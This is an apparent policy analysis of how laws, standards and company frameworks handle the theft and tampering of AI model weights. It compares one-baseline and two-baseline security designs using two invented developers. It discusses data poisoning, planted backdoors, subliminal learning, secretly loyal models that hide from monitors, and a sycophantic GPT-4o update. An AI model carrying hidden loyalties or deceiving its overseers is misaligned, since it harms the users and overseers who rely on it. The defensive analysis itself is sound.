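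An earlier presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), explains some of the thinking. It starts with the losses that a data center must avoid and only then considers particular threats. Comer and Young removed every feature the center could do without, which left fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what anyone can bring in. Users have to tolerate delays. They see limited promise in adding controls to a general-purpose data center. The SL5 draft is closer to that approach, since it adds requirements to an existing catalog, but it also has to allow for training and research, which need software that changes often.

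| | SL5 draft | RAND's inference center |
|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
| Weights | Change during training | Fixed |
| Software | Changes, with testing and signatures | Fixed |
| New training data | Arrives constantly | None needed |
| Suggested users | Leading AI companies | National security, emergency services and pilot projects |

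Because the weights no longer change, a center of this kind could check them against a single approved hash every time it loads them. No training takes place there, so a malicious document in a user's question can mislead the model only while it answers that question. To change the model for everyone, an attacker would have to replace the weight file or break into the building's systems, and theft mainly requires the same access. Theft and tampering therefore call for more similar controls here than during training.

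The design severely limits how a model can be used, and RAND does not recommend it for general purposes. A popular chatbot could hardly work with intermittent connections and software that never changes. The design also protects the model only once it arrives at the center. If someone planted a backdoor during training, the approved hash would match the backdoored model, and the center's defenses would keep anyone from altering it.

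The SL5 team is now working on the harder problem of protecting companies' everyday research. It is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading AI companies, according to MATS, a research training program where several of the draft's writers are mentors. Another MATS page, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, lists the team's plans, which include a new version of the standard and work with NIST on voluntary industry standards.

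## How laws and company frameworks treat theft and modification

The SL5 draft is voluntary, but three American states have passed laws that bind, or will soon bind, large AI developers. All three laws cover theft and tampering in a single phrase, and none describes the attackers a developer has to withstand.

### One phrase in three state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and the law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics. The seventh, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), is how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by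 internal or external parties".

Transfer here means theft, and modification includes at least some tampering. The only description of the adversary is "internal or external parties", which covers anyone from an intern to a foreign intelligence service.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same phrase (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026) and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires slightly more than California's law, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. Illinois's SB 315 also uses the phrase (Illinois General Assembly, bill text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Developers there must have frameworks from January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

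In *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the lawyer Lisa Nee interprets the Illinois law as requiring safeguards against theft and tampering from January 2027. The bill covers both, but its framework requirement takes effect a year later, and it lets each developer decide what the safeguards are.

### What counts as modifying the weights

An intruder who replaces a checkpoint has plainly modified the weights without authorization. Poisoned training data is a harder case because the weights change during a training run that the developer ordered.

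On a narrow reading, training on poisoned data isn't an unauthorized modification, because the developer authorized the training. On a broad reading, the effects of the poison are unauthorized, because the developer authorized training only on data it believed to be clean. The laws' focus on catastrophic harm favors the broad reading, but the reference to cybersecurity practices that "secure" weights favors the narrow one, since it suggests guarding files. A developer that adopted the narrow reading could write a framework without mentioning training data. Neither reading covers a change to a system prompt, like the one at xAI, because a prompt isn't part of the weights.

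Another problem is that the laws require developers to describe protection against theft and modification only for "unreleased" weights. Releasing weights removes the risk of theft, because nobody needs to steal what anyone can download. But the risk of modification remains if the developer also runs the model for paying customers, because an intruder could still alter the copy on its servers.

### When a developer has to report

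California, New York and Illinois also require developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of model weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* gives the same definition for the Illinois law as signed. California gives developers 15 days to report. New York's amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Illinois also sets 72 hours.

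Suppose an employee copies a model's weights on March 1 and sells them, and the developer finds out about the copying on March 20. The buyer uses the model in an attack that injures someone on October 1, and the developer learns of the connection on October 10. The developer would have to report by October 25 under California's rule and by October 13 under New York's. Neither rule would require a report in March, when investigators might still have found the buyer before he used the model.

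The laws' 24-hour rule for emergencies does not fill this gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only after it has hurt someone.

Harm from a "catastrophic risk" can also require a report. The term means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from certain acts by a model. New York's bill explicitly excludes a fall in the developer's share price from the $1 billion, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the same exclusion in its analysis of SB 53. The thefts and tampering at Google, Meta, ByteDance and xAI caused no known injuries or damage on this scale, so they would not have met either threshold.

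Tampering can also be reportable under a rule that has no equivalent for stolen weights. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A secretly loyal model that hid from its monitors might be reportable before it had hurt anyone, regardless of who planted the loyalty.

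### The EU code makes developers name their attackers

The European Union comes closer to requiring a threat baseline. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research center, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it that year. Its security commitment covers unauthorized release, unauthorized access and theft.

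Signatories to the code must set a "Security Goal", and their security measures depend on it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the goal must specify which threat actors signatories intend to protect against, including insiders. The code sets no minimum strength for those attackers, so a signatory could choose weak ones, but it must state its choice openly enough for a regulator to question it.

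The code also mentions altered data. ASIS International lists four measures against insiders, including checking training data for signs of tampering and checking the backgrounds of people with "read or write access" to unreleased weights. That phrase covers both threats, because a thief needs read access and a tamperer needs write access. It is odd to list the data check as an insider measure, since outsiders can poison data too, though a good check would work no matter who had tampered with the data.

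The commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are free to download. A thief has little reason to steal such a model, but its users can still be harmed if someone tampers with it.

Reporting rules are stricter than in the American states. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one has been injured. A poisoned web page might not trigger this duty because it involves no breach of the developer's systems.

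### Separate risks in the US defense act

Section 1513 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 lists theft and tampering as separate risks. The act became law on December 18, 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The law firm Freshfields quotes the risks the framework must address, which include data poisoning in the supply chain, "adversarial tampering" and "unintended exposure or theft". Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) adds insider threats to the list.

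That framework therefore has to address theft and tampering separately, but the act does not describe how capable the attackers are. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) explains that the act's requirements will reach contractors only once the department adds the framework to its purchasing rules and its cybersecurity certification program.

Section 1512 covers model tampering and data leakage in the department's own use of AI. It also called for a report on threats and security measures by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

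Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from "theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries", in the words of the legal publication Lawfare. This specifies the type of adversary, but the category is still wide because it covers RAND's top two tiers.

### What the companies commit to

Leading developers have been more specific than legislators about attackers, but mostly for theft.

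In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to be "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights of models that need its ASL-3 level of protection. It planned for criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, hacktivists, ordinary employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programs that target Anthropic specifically, a handful of other groups with similar resources, sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state. This commitment is close to a full threat baseline, with an adversary, an outcome and a level of confidence, but the outcome did not include altered training data.

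Anthropic excluded the strongest outside attackers because an ASL-3 model should not add much to the harm they could already do. This reasoning makes sense for theft, since a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from stealing a model that helps amateurs. It doesn't apply to tampering, because a state that plants a backdoor benefits from other people's reliance on the model, even if the model adds little to the state's own abilities. If Anthropic wrote a tampering baseline, it would need to include these attackers or find another reason to exclude them.

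Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, so the 2025 list may not match the policy's current wording. The company does consider tampering elsewhere, including in its risk report from the same month.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" capability level. It calls for threat modeling, layered defenses and tight access control, mainly to prevent exfiltration. It does not specify which attackers these measures should stop or which they may let through, and it has no separate standard for altered training data. The access controls would also hinder some tamperers, but outsiders could not tell from the framework which ones.

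Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level from RAND's scale for each dangerous capability, from SL2 for help with biological weapons to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. Each level specifies which attackers a developer should be able to stop from stealing a model. The levels don't do the same for tampering, which RAND's study left out. DeepMind presents them as recommendations for the whole industry, which makes them weaker than a commitment by one company.

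### NIST's unfinished overlays

All three state laws require frameworks to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, so a good federal standard could supply some of the missing detail. NIST is working on "overlays", which adapt its general catalog of security controls to particular kinds of AI. The project's name changed to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

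The latest overlay document on that page, NIST (2026), is a January 2026 outline for organizations that use predictive models to schedule machine repairs or screen job applicants. The overlay for AI developers is the third of four planned. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it is meant to connect the catalog to the agency's advice on secure software development and on misuse of powerful models. NIST had planned to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027.

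The outline has separate controls for exfiltration and integrity, but its notes on exfiltration connect the two. They warn that stolen information about a model can help someone subvert it later, and that an attacker may plant data to extract more. The exfiltration control applies only once the model is in use, because NIST reasons that a leak may do less harm during training. Leaving out training would be a serious mistake for a leading AI developer, because a checkpoint from the last week of training is almost as valuable as the finished model, though NIST's reasoning may hold for a model that schedules repairs.

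NIST expects organizations to do their own threat modeling and does not specify an adversary. It assumes that they run "moderate impact" systems, though it plans to revisit that assumption. Under FIPS 199, the federal standard behind the rating, agencies rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately as low, moderate or high. A model with published weights could be low on confidentiality and high on integrity. But the highest of the three ratings determines the starting set of controls, so this model would get the high-impact set, including protections against theft that it doesn't need, unless someone adjusted the set.

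In November 2026 NIST released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, open for comment until December 18. It classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (NIST (2026)). Those are most of the terms a threat baseline needs, but the developer or a regulator would still have to choose which attacker to assume.

The table compares the texts. For the companies it uses the 2025 versions.

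| Text | Status in December 2026 | Theft | Modification | Adversary | Different duties for the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes | Yes, of weights | "Internal or external parties" | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Yes | Yes, of weights | Same phrase | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frameworks and audits from 2028 | Yes | Yes, of weights | Same phrase | No |
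| EU code | Voluntary, in use | Yes | In part, through checks on training data | Developer must specify | A few |
| Defense act, section 1513 | Law; contractors' duties depend on purchasing rules | Yes | Yes, including poisoned data | None beyond insiders | Separate risks to address |
| Defense act, section 6601 | Law; calls for guidance | Yes | Yes, as "sabotage" | Nation-states | No |
| Anthropic | Rewritten in 2026 | Yes | No | Detailed list, with exclusions | Theft only |
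| OpenAI | Company policy | Yes | No separate standard | Not listed | Theft only |
| Google DeepMind | Company policy | Yes | No | RAND's tiers | Theft only |
| NIST overlays | Outline; no developer overlay yet | Yes | Yes | None | Separate controls |

### What happens when a law names no adversary

Under the state laws, a developer chooses which adversary to defend against. It could plan for a lone amateur, publish a framework with defenses that would stop one, follow it, and probably comply. Illinois's annual audits would not change this. The auditor must be independent and can see unredacted documents, but reports only on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. Because the law doesn't specify an adversary that the defenses must stop, the auditor cannot report that they are too weak to meet that requirement. The NRC can judge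 whether a reactor's defenses are too weak because its mock attackers have a set strength.

The penalties also give developers a reason to promise less. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and failing to follow one's own framework is a violation. A developer that promises to withstand a foreign intelligence service can therefore be fined for skipping a promised control, while a competitor that promises only basic precautions and takes them faces no such fine.

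Putting both acts in one phrase creates a different weakness, because a developer can appear to address both while working mainly on theft. Limiting who can open the weight files helps against both transfer and modification, and capping outgoing data helps against transfer. A developer could describe these two measures and appear to have covered both acts without checking any training documents for tampering.

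Legislators had some reason not to specify an adversary in the statute, since they cannot amend it each time attackers improve. The NRC avoids this problem by keeping the details of its baselines in non-public documents, but the state laws set up nothing similar. New York could probably add such a system without a new law, because its act creates an office that can write rules, consider extra reporting requirements and have developers send it their frameworks. The office could ask each developer to state, in confidence, which attackers it expects to stop from copying its weights and which it expects to stop from changing its weights or training data.

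## One baseline or two, tried on two invented developers

A regulator that asks developers which attackers they expect to stop also has to decide what form the answer should take. There are three main designs:

| Design | Adversary | Outcome to prevent | Controls and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | One | One, such as unauthorized access to the model | One set |
| Shared adversary | One | Theft and tampering, listed separately | One set for each outcome |
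| Two baselines | One for theft, another for tampering | Theft in one, tampering in the other | One set for each baseline |

The SL5 draft standard is closest to the shared-adversary design because Thiergart and colleagues assume one attacker but list several outcomes. The US nuclear rule has two baselines, but their public descriptions of the attacker are now nearly identical.

American agencies already use something like the shared-adversary design for their most sensitive computers. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets the rules in *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022). The committee assumes that every organization running such systems has insider threats, and that advanced attackers may already have broken in. Agencies rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and a table shows which of the three each control protects.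 One control can protect several. For other federal systems, the NIST baselines by Ross and Pillitteri provide one set of controls for each overall impact level, which is closer to a single baseline. CNSS keeps the ratings separate so that agencies start with a more specific set of controls and have less to adjust.

### Alder and Birch

Alder and Birch are invented companies, and the entries in their tables are illustrative judgments. Both train large models on public web text and private examples. Alder keeps its weights secret and sells access to the model on its own servers.

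| Alder | Theft | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A foreign intelligence service with 100 specialists and one recruited employee | The same service; an executive acting for himself; outsiders who post poisoned text |
| Access needed | An account or machine that can read the weights | Permission to change weights, data or code; none for public text |
| Outcome to prevent | A usable copy of the weights leaves Alder's control | A model with a hidden, unauthorized behavior reaches customers |
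| Moment of no return | The thief has enough of the file to rebuild the model | Customers act on what the altered model produces |
| Main controls | A cap on outgoing data; few people who can open the weights | Data screening; signed checkpoints; training records; audits |
| Test of success | A hired team fails to take out a dummy file the size of the weights | Auditors find harmless backdoors that a hired team has planted |

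Birch tests each model for two months and then publishes the weights. It earns its money by helping other companies use them.

| Birch | Theft | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A rival that wants the model early | A foreign intelligence service; outsiders who post poisoned text; anyone who alters copies after release |
| Access needed | A machine that holds the unreleased weights | Birch's systems; none for public text or for copies on other people's sites |
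| Outcome to prevent | A full copy leaves before release day | A widely used version has a hidden, unauthorized behavior |
| Moment of no return | The copy leaves, though release day ends most of its value | Users download the altered version |
| Main controls | Ordinary limits on access | Data screening; training records; audits before release; a signature on the whole release |
| Test of success | A hired team fails to take out a dummy file before release | Auditors find planted backdoors before release, and users' software rejects an altered copy |

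The two companies differ most in when tampering becomes irreversible. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* by comparing two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published that model's weights, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Nobody had tampered with either model, but a backdoor would leave a developer in the same position. If Birch's model were as popular and someone found a backdoor ten days after release, people would already have downloaded the model about a million times.

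Birch also has to worry about copies it did not make. Many people run compressed versions of published models, often prepared by strangers. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular compressed format on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 198 that contained a model file, none recorded the software environment used to produce it. Without that record, an outsider couldn't simply recreate the file from the original weights and compare the two. Birch's signature on the original would not cover these copies. A signature from whoever compressed the model would show who made the copy, but not that it matched Birch's original.

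The problem looks fixable. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings, they rebuilt seven of eight test files exactly on one common type of processor. Birch could publish its own compressed versions along with the settings. It should also sign the entire release, not just the weights. Together with a check whenever the model runs, this would prevent the attack described in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), which uses templates and other small files that come with a model and that developers often leave unsigned. The public site is another weak point. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that attackers can use a central repository to pass malicious models to many users.

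### Birch as a power reactor

Birch's closest nuclear counterpart is a power reactor, which has to meet only the sabotage baseline. eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, the current rule, requires guards to search arriving vehicles for anything usable for sabotage. The owner must also keep checking that people with unescorted access are trustworthy, so that an insider cannot help damage the reactor core. By the same logic, Birch should vet people more carefully if they can change its data or code than if they can only read the weights.

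Birch's unreleased weights resemble the reactor's fresh fuel, which has its own, less demanding rules against theft. The comparison is weaker after release, because a reactor stays behind its owner's fence and the owner can shut it down. Birch's model runs on other people's machines, so most of Birch's protection has to work before release.

A single baseline suits neither company. At Alder, "unauthorized access to the model" covers a thief and an intruder who swaps a checkpoint, but not an outsider who posts poisoned text without accessing the model. At Birch, the phrase means little after release, when everyone has permission to access the model. A regulator could change the wording to "theft or tampering", but Birch would then have to prevent the theft of a file it was about to release publicly.

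Under the shared-adversary design, Birch could drop theft from its list of outcomes, but it would still be planning for an attacker who breaks in, and several of its adversaries don't need to break in. Two baselines would fit both companies, but they would mean more documents to write and review, and perhaps two security teams that rarely talk.

### Reasons to keep one baseline

A foreign intelligence service that can steal a model can usually tamper with one too. Even Banerjee and Aarne, who want tampering to get more attention, oppose a separate standard for it because competing standards would fragment the requirements. They would add protections against tampering to the standards that already cover theft, at three levels that match RAND's top three tiers of attacker. A single standard can still contain two baselines, as the nuclear rule does. RAND's tiers cover disgruntled employees as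 well as intruders, but they rank attackers largely by budget and number of people, which are poor measures of how dangerous a disloyal executive or outsiders posting text could be.

A related argument is that people with access to alter weights can often copy them too. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends that developers harden every interface to the weights, including the ones employees use, against both exfiltration and changes by one person acting alone. For example, Alder could have engineers submit training jobs through a program that never lets them open the weight file and requires a second person to approve each job. This one control would hinder both a thief and a tamperer, but it would not stop a data contractor from adding poisoned examples, because the contractor never uses the program.

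Attackers can also choose whichever attack is more likely to succeed. Suppose a state would be equally happy to steal or ruin Alder's model, and has a 20% chance of stealing it and a 60% chance of tampering with it successfully. If Alder spends its whole budget on cutting the chance of theft to 5%, the state will tamper with the model and still have a 60% chance of success. Planning for theft and tampering together would make this mistake easier to avoid.

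The argument is a good reason to have one security budget but not one baseline, because most attackers prefer either theft or tampering. A country that needs a working model gains nothing by ruining someone else's, and a saboteur has little use for a copy. Alder also can't tell which of its two defenses is weaker unless it has measured each separately, and a single pass mark would hide the difference.

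Stolen weights could also help an attacker tamper with a model, by preparing a convincing replacement or by poisoning its training data. Banerjee describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers prompted a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This "subliminal learning" worked only when both models started from the same base model. A spy who stole Alder's base model could therefore give a copy some hidden trait, have it write harmless-looking examples, and try to get them into Alder's training data.

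Theft controls have this advantage at Alder but not at Birch, where the spy could simply download the base model. Even then, the trick would help the spy only if Birch kept training from the model it had published. Alder can also account for the connection between theft and tampering without merging its baselines, by assuming that a tamperer already has a copy of the weights. The IAEA similarly tells nuclear planners to ignore existing defenses when judging what an adversary could do.

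Cost is the most practical objection to two baselines. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centers to take tens of billions of dollars, and developers would not want to pay for them twice. Banerjee and Aarne say that many protections against tampering also slow developers' work, which discourages companies from adopting them.

Suppose Alder spends $60 million a year on controls that help against both theft and tampering, such as staff vetting and signed code. It spends another $25 million on controls against theft alone and $15 million on controls against tampering alone, for a total of $100 million. If two departments each bought their own copy of the shared controls, the total would be $160 million, but the wasted $60 million would come from how Alder organized itself. At a Category I fuel facility, the same guards and fences serve both nuclear baselines. If Alder shared its controls in the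 same way, the main added expense of a second baseline would be writing it and running a second kind of test.

### Reasons to have two

Some adversaries want only one of the two outcomes. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who poisons an advanced model's training data so that the model will secretly help him seize power. If he is an executive at Alder, he doesn't need to steal anything. Adding him to Alder's list, as a defender of the shared-adversary design might suggest, would mean describing a second adversary, because he has authority over the security staff and the foreign spies don't. A test that covers him has to involve outsiders who don't report to him, whereas Alder's own staff could run a test against the spies.

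Poisoning may also require no access to Alder's systems. The experiments with 250 documents suggest that an outsider with little money might be able to plant a simple backdoor. A data filter treats a given document the same way whoever wrote it, but Alder still has to decide how much poison to expect, how many people might try at once, and whether they know how the filter works. Testing the filter against an amateur who guesses is different from testing it against a spy who has read its code, and a baseline limited to intruders would omit the amateur.

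Theft and tampering also differ in whether the developer can undo them. Alder can't retrieve stolen weights, but it can withdraw an altered model. However, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that backdoors are hard to find and even harder to remove, because nobody can check weights entry by entry or roll them back to a clean state.

A developer with good records has a chance to undo tampering, at least during training. Suppose poison enters a 90-day training run on day 20 and Alder finds it on day 60. If the records show when the poison arrived, Alder can go back to the checkpoint from day 19 and repeat about 40 days of work. After release, Alder can offer customers an older model while it trains a new one, but it can't take back software they have already built with the altered model. Alder's chance to undo tampering shrinks with time but continues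 after release, which justifies further audits, though these would do nothing about a theft. At Birch the chance mostly ends on release day, and after that tampering is about as hard to reverse as theft is at Alder.

### Who pays for a hidden backdoor

Developers have a commercial reason to protect their weights, because a thief takes something they sell. Nevo points out that they have much less reason to worry about some kinds of tampering. If a foreign adversary plants a backdoor to use in a war, it doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime.

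Invented figures show how far this could distort Alder's spending. Suppose theft and a wartime backdoor each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year:

| | Loss to Alder | Loss to everyone else | Alder's expected loss per year | Everyone's expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | $2 billion | None | $20 million | $20 million |
| Wartime backdoor | $100 million | $50 billion | $1 million | $501 million |

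Alder would lose 20 times as much from theft as from the backdoor, so it has a reason to spend most of its security budget on preventing theft. For society, the backdoor is 25 times worse than the theft. These figures understate the harm from theft, since a stolen model can also hurt people outside the company, but Alder would have the same bias as long as customers and the public suffered most of the harm from tampering. Under a single baseline, Alder could follow its own interests and still look secure. A separate outcome for tampering, with its own test, would reveal weak protection against it.

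A company that shipped a backdoored model would also lose customers' trust, and Banerjee and Aarne agree that reputation gives developers some incentive to prevent backdoors. But the incentive depends on somebody finding the backdoor. Alder is best placed to look, and it would suffer most from the news. A careful audit could therefore leave Alder worse off in the short term than no audit.

Nevo uses the point about incentives to argue for government help with AI security in general, including security against theft. The same essay adds that companies in a race fall behind if they spend heavily on security and their competitors do not. So the argument supports outside requirements more directly than it supports two baselines. But it also means that a regulator who lets developers divide their effort as they choose should expect them to neglect tampering. Birch has little to lose from theft,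 so its only strong commercial reason to invest in security is its reputation.

### Testing developers by poisoning their models

In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono proposes a test of whether developers can catch tampering. A new office under the US Defense and Commerce departments would run a $250 million pilot. A red team, playing the attacker, would try to poison sources of training data in harmless but detectable ways, and a blue team would try to detect and stop the poisoning. In a separate task, red teams would try to get into developers' systems and reach the weights. Each task would go to two contractors, at $10 million apiece.

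Separate tasks make sense because success at one is little evidence of success at the other. Suppose Alder's red team spends a month inside the network and can't get the dummy weights past the cap on outgoing data. Alder has passed a test against theft, but the test didn't check whether its filters would catch a poisoned web page. Likewise, if auditors find every planted backdoor, that doesn't show Alder can stop someone from copying the weights.

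Banerjee and Aarne also recommend two kinds of exercise. Intelligence agencies would try to break in, and private machine learning specialists would try to corrupt a model, starting with whatever level of access the organizers gave them. Few teams are good at both. The drawback is that real attackers may combine the two, for example by stealing a filter's design and then writing poisoned data that gets past it. To test for this, the organizers could give the specialists only the files and passwords that the first team obtained.

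Both proposals use a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver as their template. A team from the National Security Agency used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American military networks and infrastructure, and found the defenses inadequate. The exercise contributed to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. It is a good precedent for testing whether outsiders can get into Alder's network, but it involved no AI models, so it offers little guidance on how to test for poison.

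Miyazono disagrees with Banerjee and Aarne about how realistic a test should be. Miyazono's red team would demonstrate its poisoning on released models. Banerjee and Aarne would keep exercises away from live training runs, because an attack might permanently corrupt a model and waste millions of dollars of computing. They prefer copies of the training system, but admit that a copy may not be realistic enough. They are also unsure how to test attacks on pre-training data, since the poison has to survive all later training before anyone can tell whether it worked.

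The pilot's timetable makes this harder. Poisoning would start on day 60, and the red team would show its results by day 180, four months later. Before Pliny's jailbreak worked on DeepSeek R1, people discussing such attacks expected planted text to take around six months to show an effect. The pilot could therefore end before its poison had reached any released model, and developers might look safer than they were.

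A cheaper partial test, which Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing, is to plant known malicious samples in the incoming data and see whether the filters catch them. Before training began, Alder could remove any samples the filters missed. This tests the filters safely, but not the auditors, who need an altered model to examine. To test the auditors, Alder could plant harmless backdoors in copies of a smaller model.

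Birch has a stronger reason to avoid live tests. If a test backdoor stayed in its published weights, Birch could not remove it from the copies people had downloaded, and anyone who learned the trigger could use it. Its red team should work only on models that Birch will never release. After release, the team could offer altered copies to a few volunteers and check that the volunteers' software refused to run those copies.

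The number of trials also matters. Suppose Birch's baseline requires auditors to find 90% of planted backdoors. Auditors who find only 70% on average would still find at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time, so a test with ten backdoors could pass a weak team. With 50 backdoors, they would reach 90% less than 1% of the time. That many trials would be practical only on fairly small models, and they would measure success against simple backdoors rather than broad secret loyalties.

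### The design that suits each developer

Alder should use the shared-adversary design for people who break in. The foreign intelligence service could steal or tamper using much of the same access, so a separate description would mostly repeat the first. Alder still needs a separate outcome and test for tampering, because a cap on outgoing data would not stop poisoning and Alder's own profits give it too little reason to look for backdoors. It also needs a short second baseline for the outsiders who post poisoned text and the executive acting for himself, because its theft baseline includes no one like them.

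Birch should have a full tampering baseline, with ordinary access rules for its weights until release. Adapting Alder's theft baseline for Birch would be a mistake, because some of Birch's adversaries alter copies on other sites without ever accessing its network.

These choices depend on what each company does with each model. Suppose Birch's two months of testing show that a new model could help people build biological weapons, and Birch decides not to publish it. The weights are then worth stealing for as long as Birch keeps them, so Birch needs Alder's theft controls for that model. Having those controls ready before testing begins would be safer, since a thief could take the weights before Birch decides.
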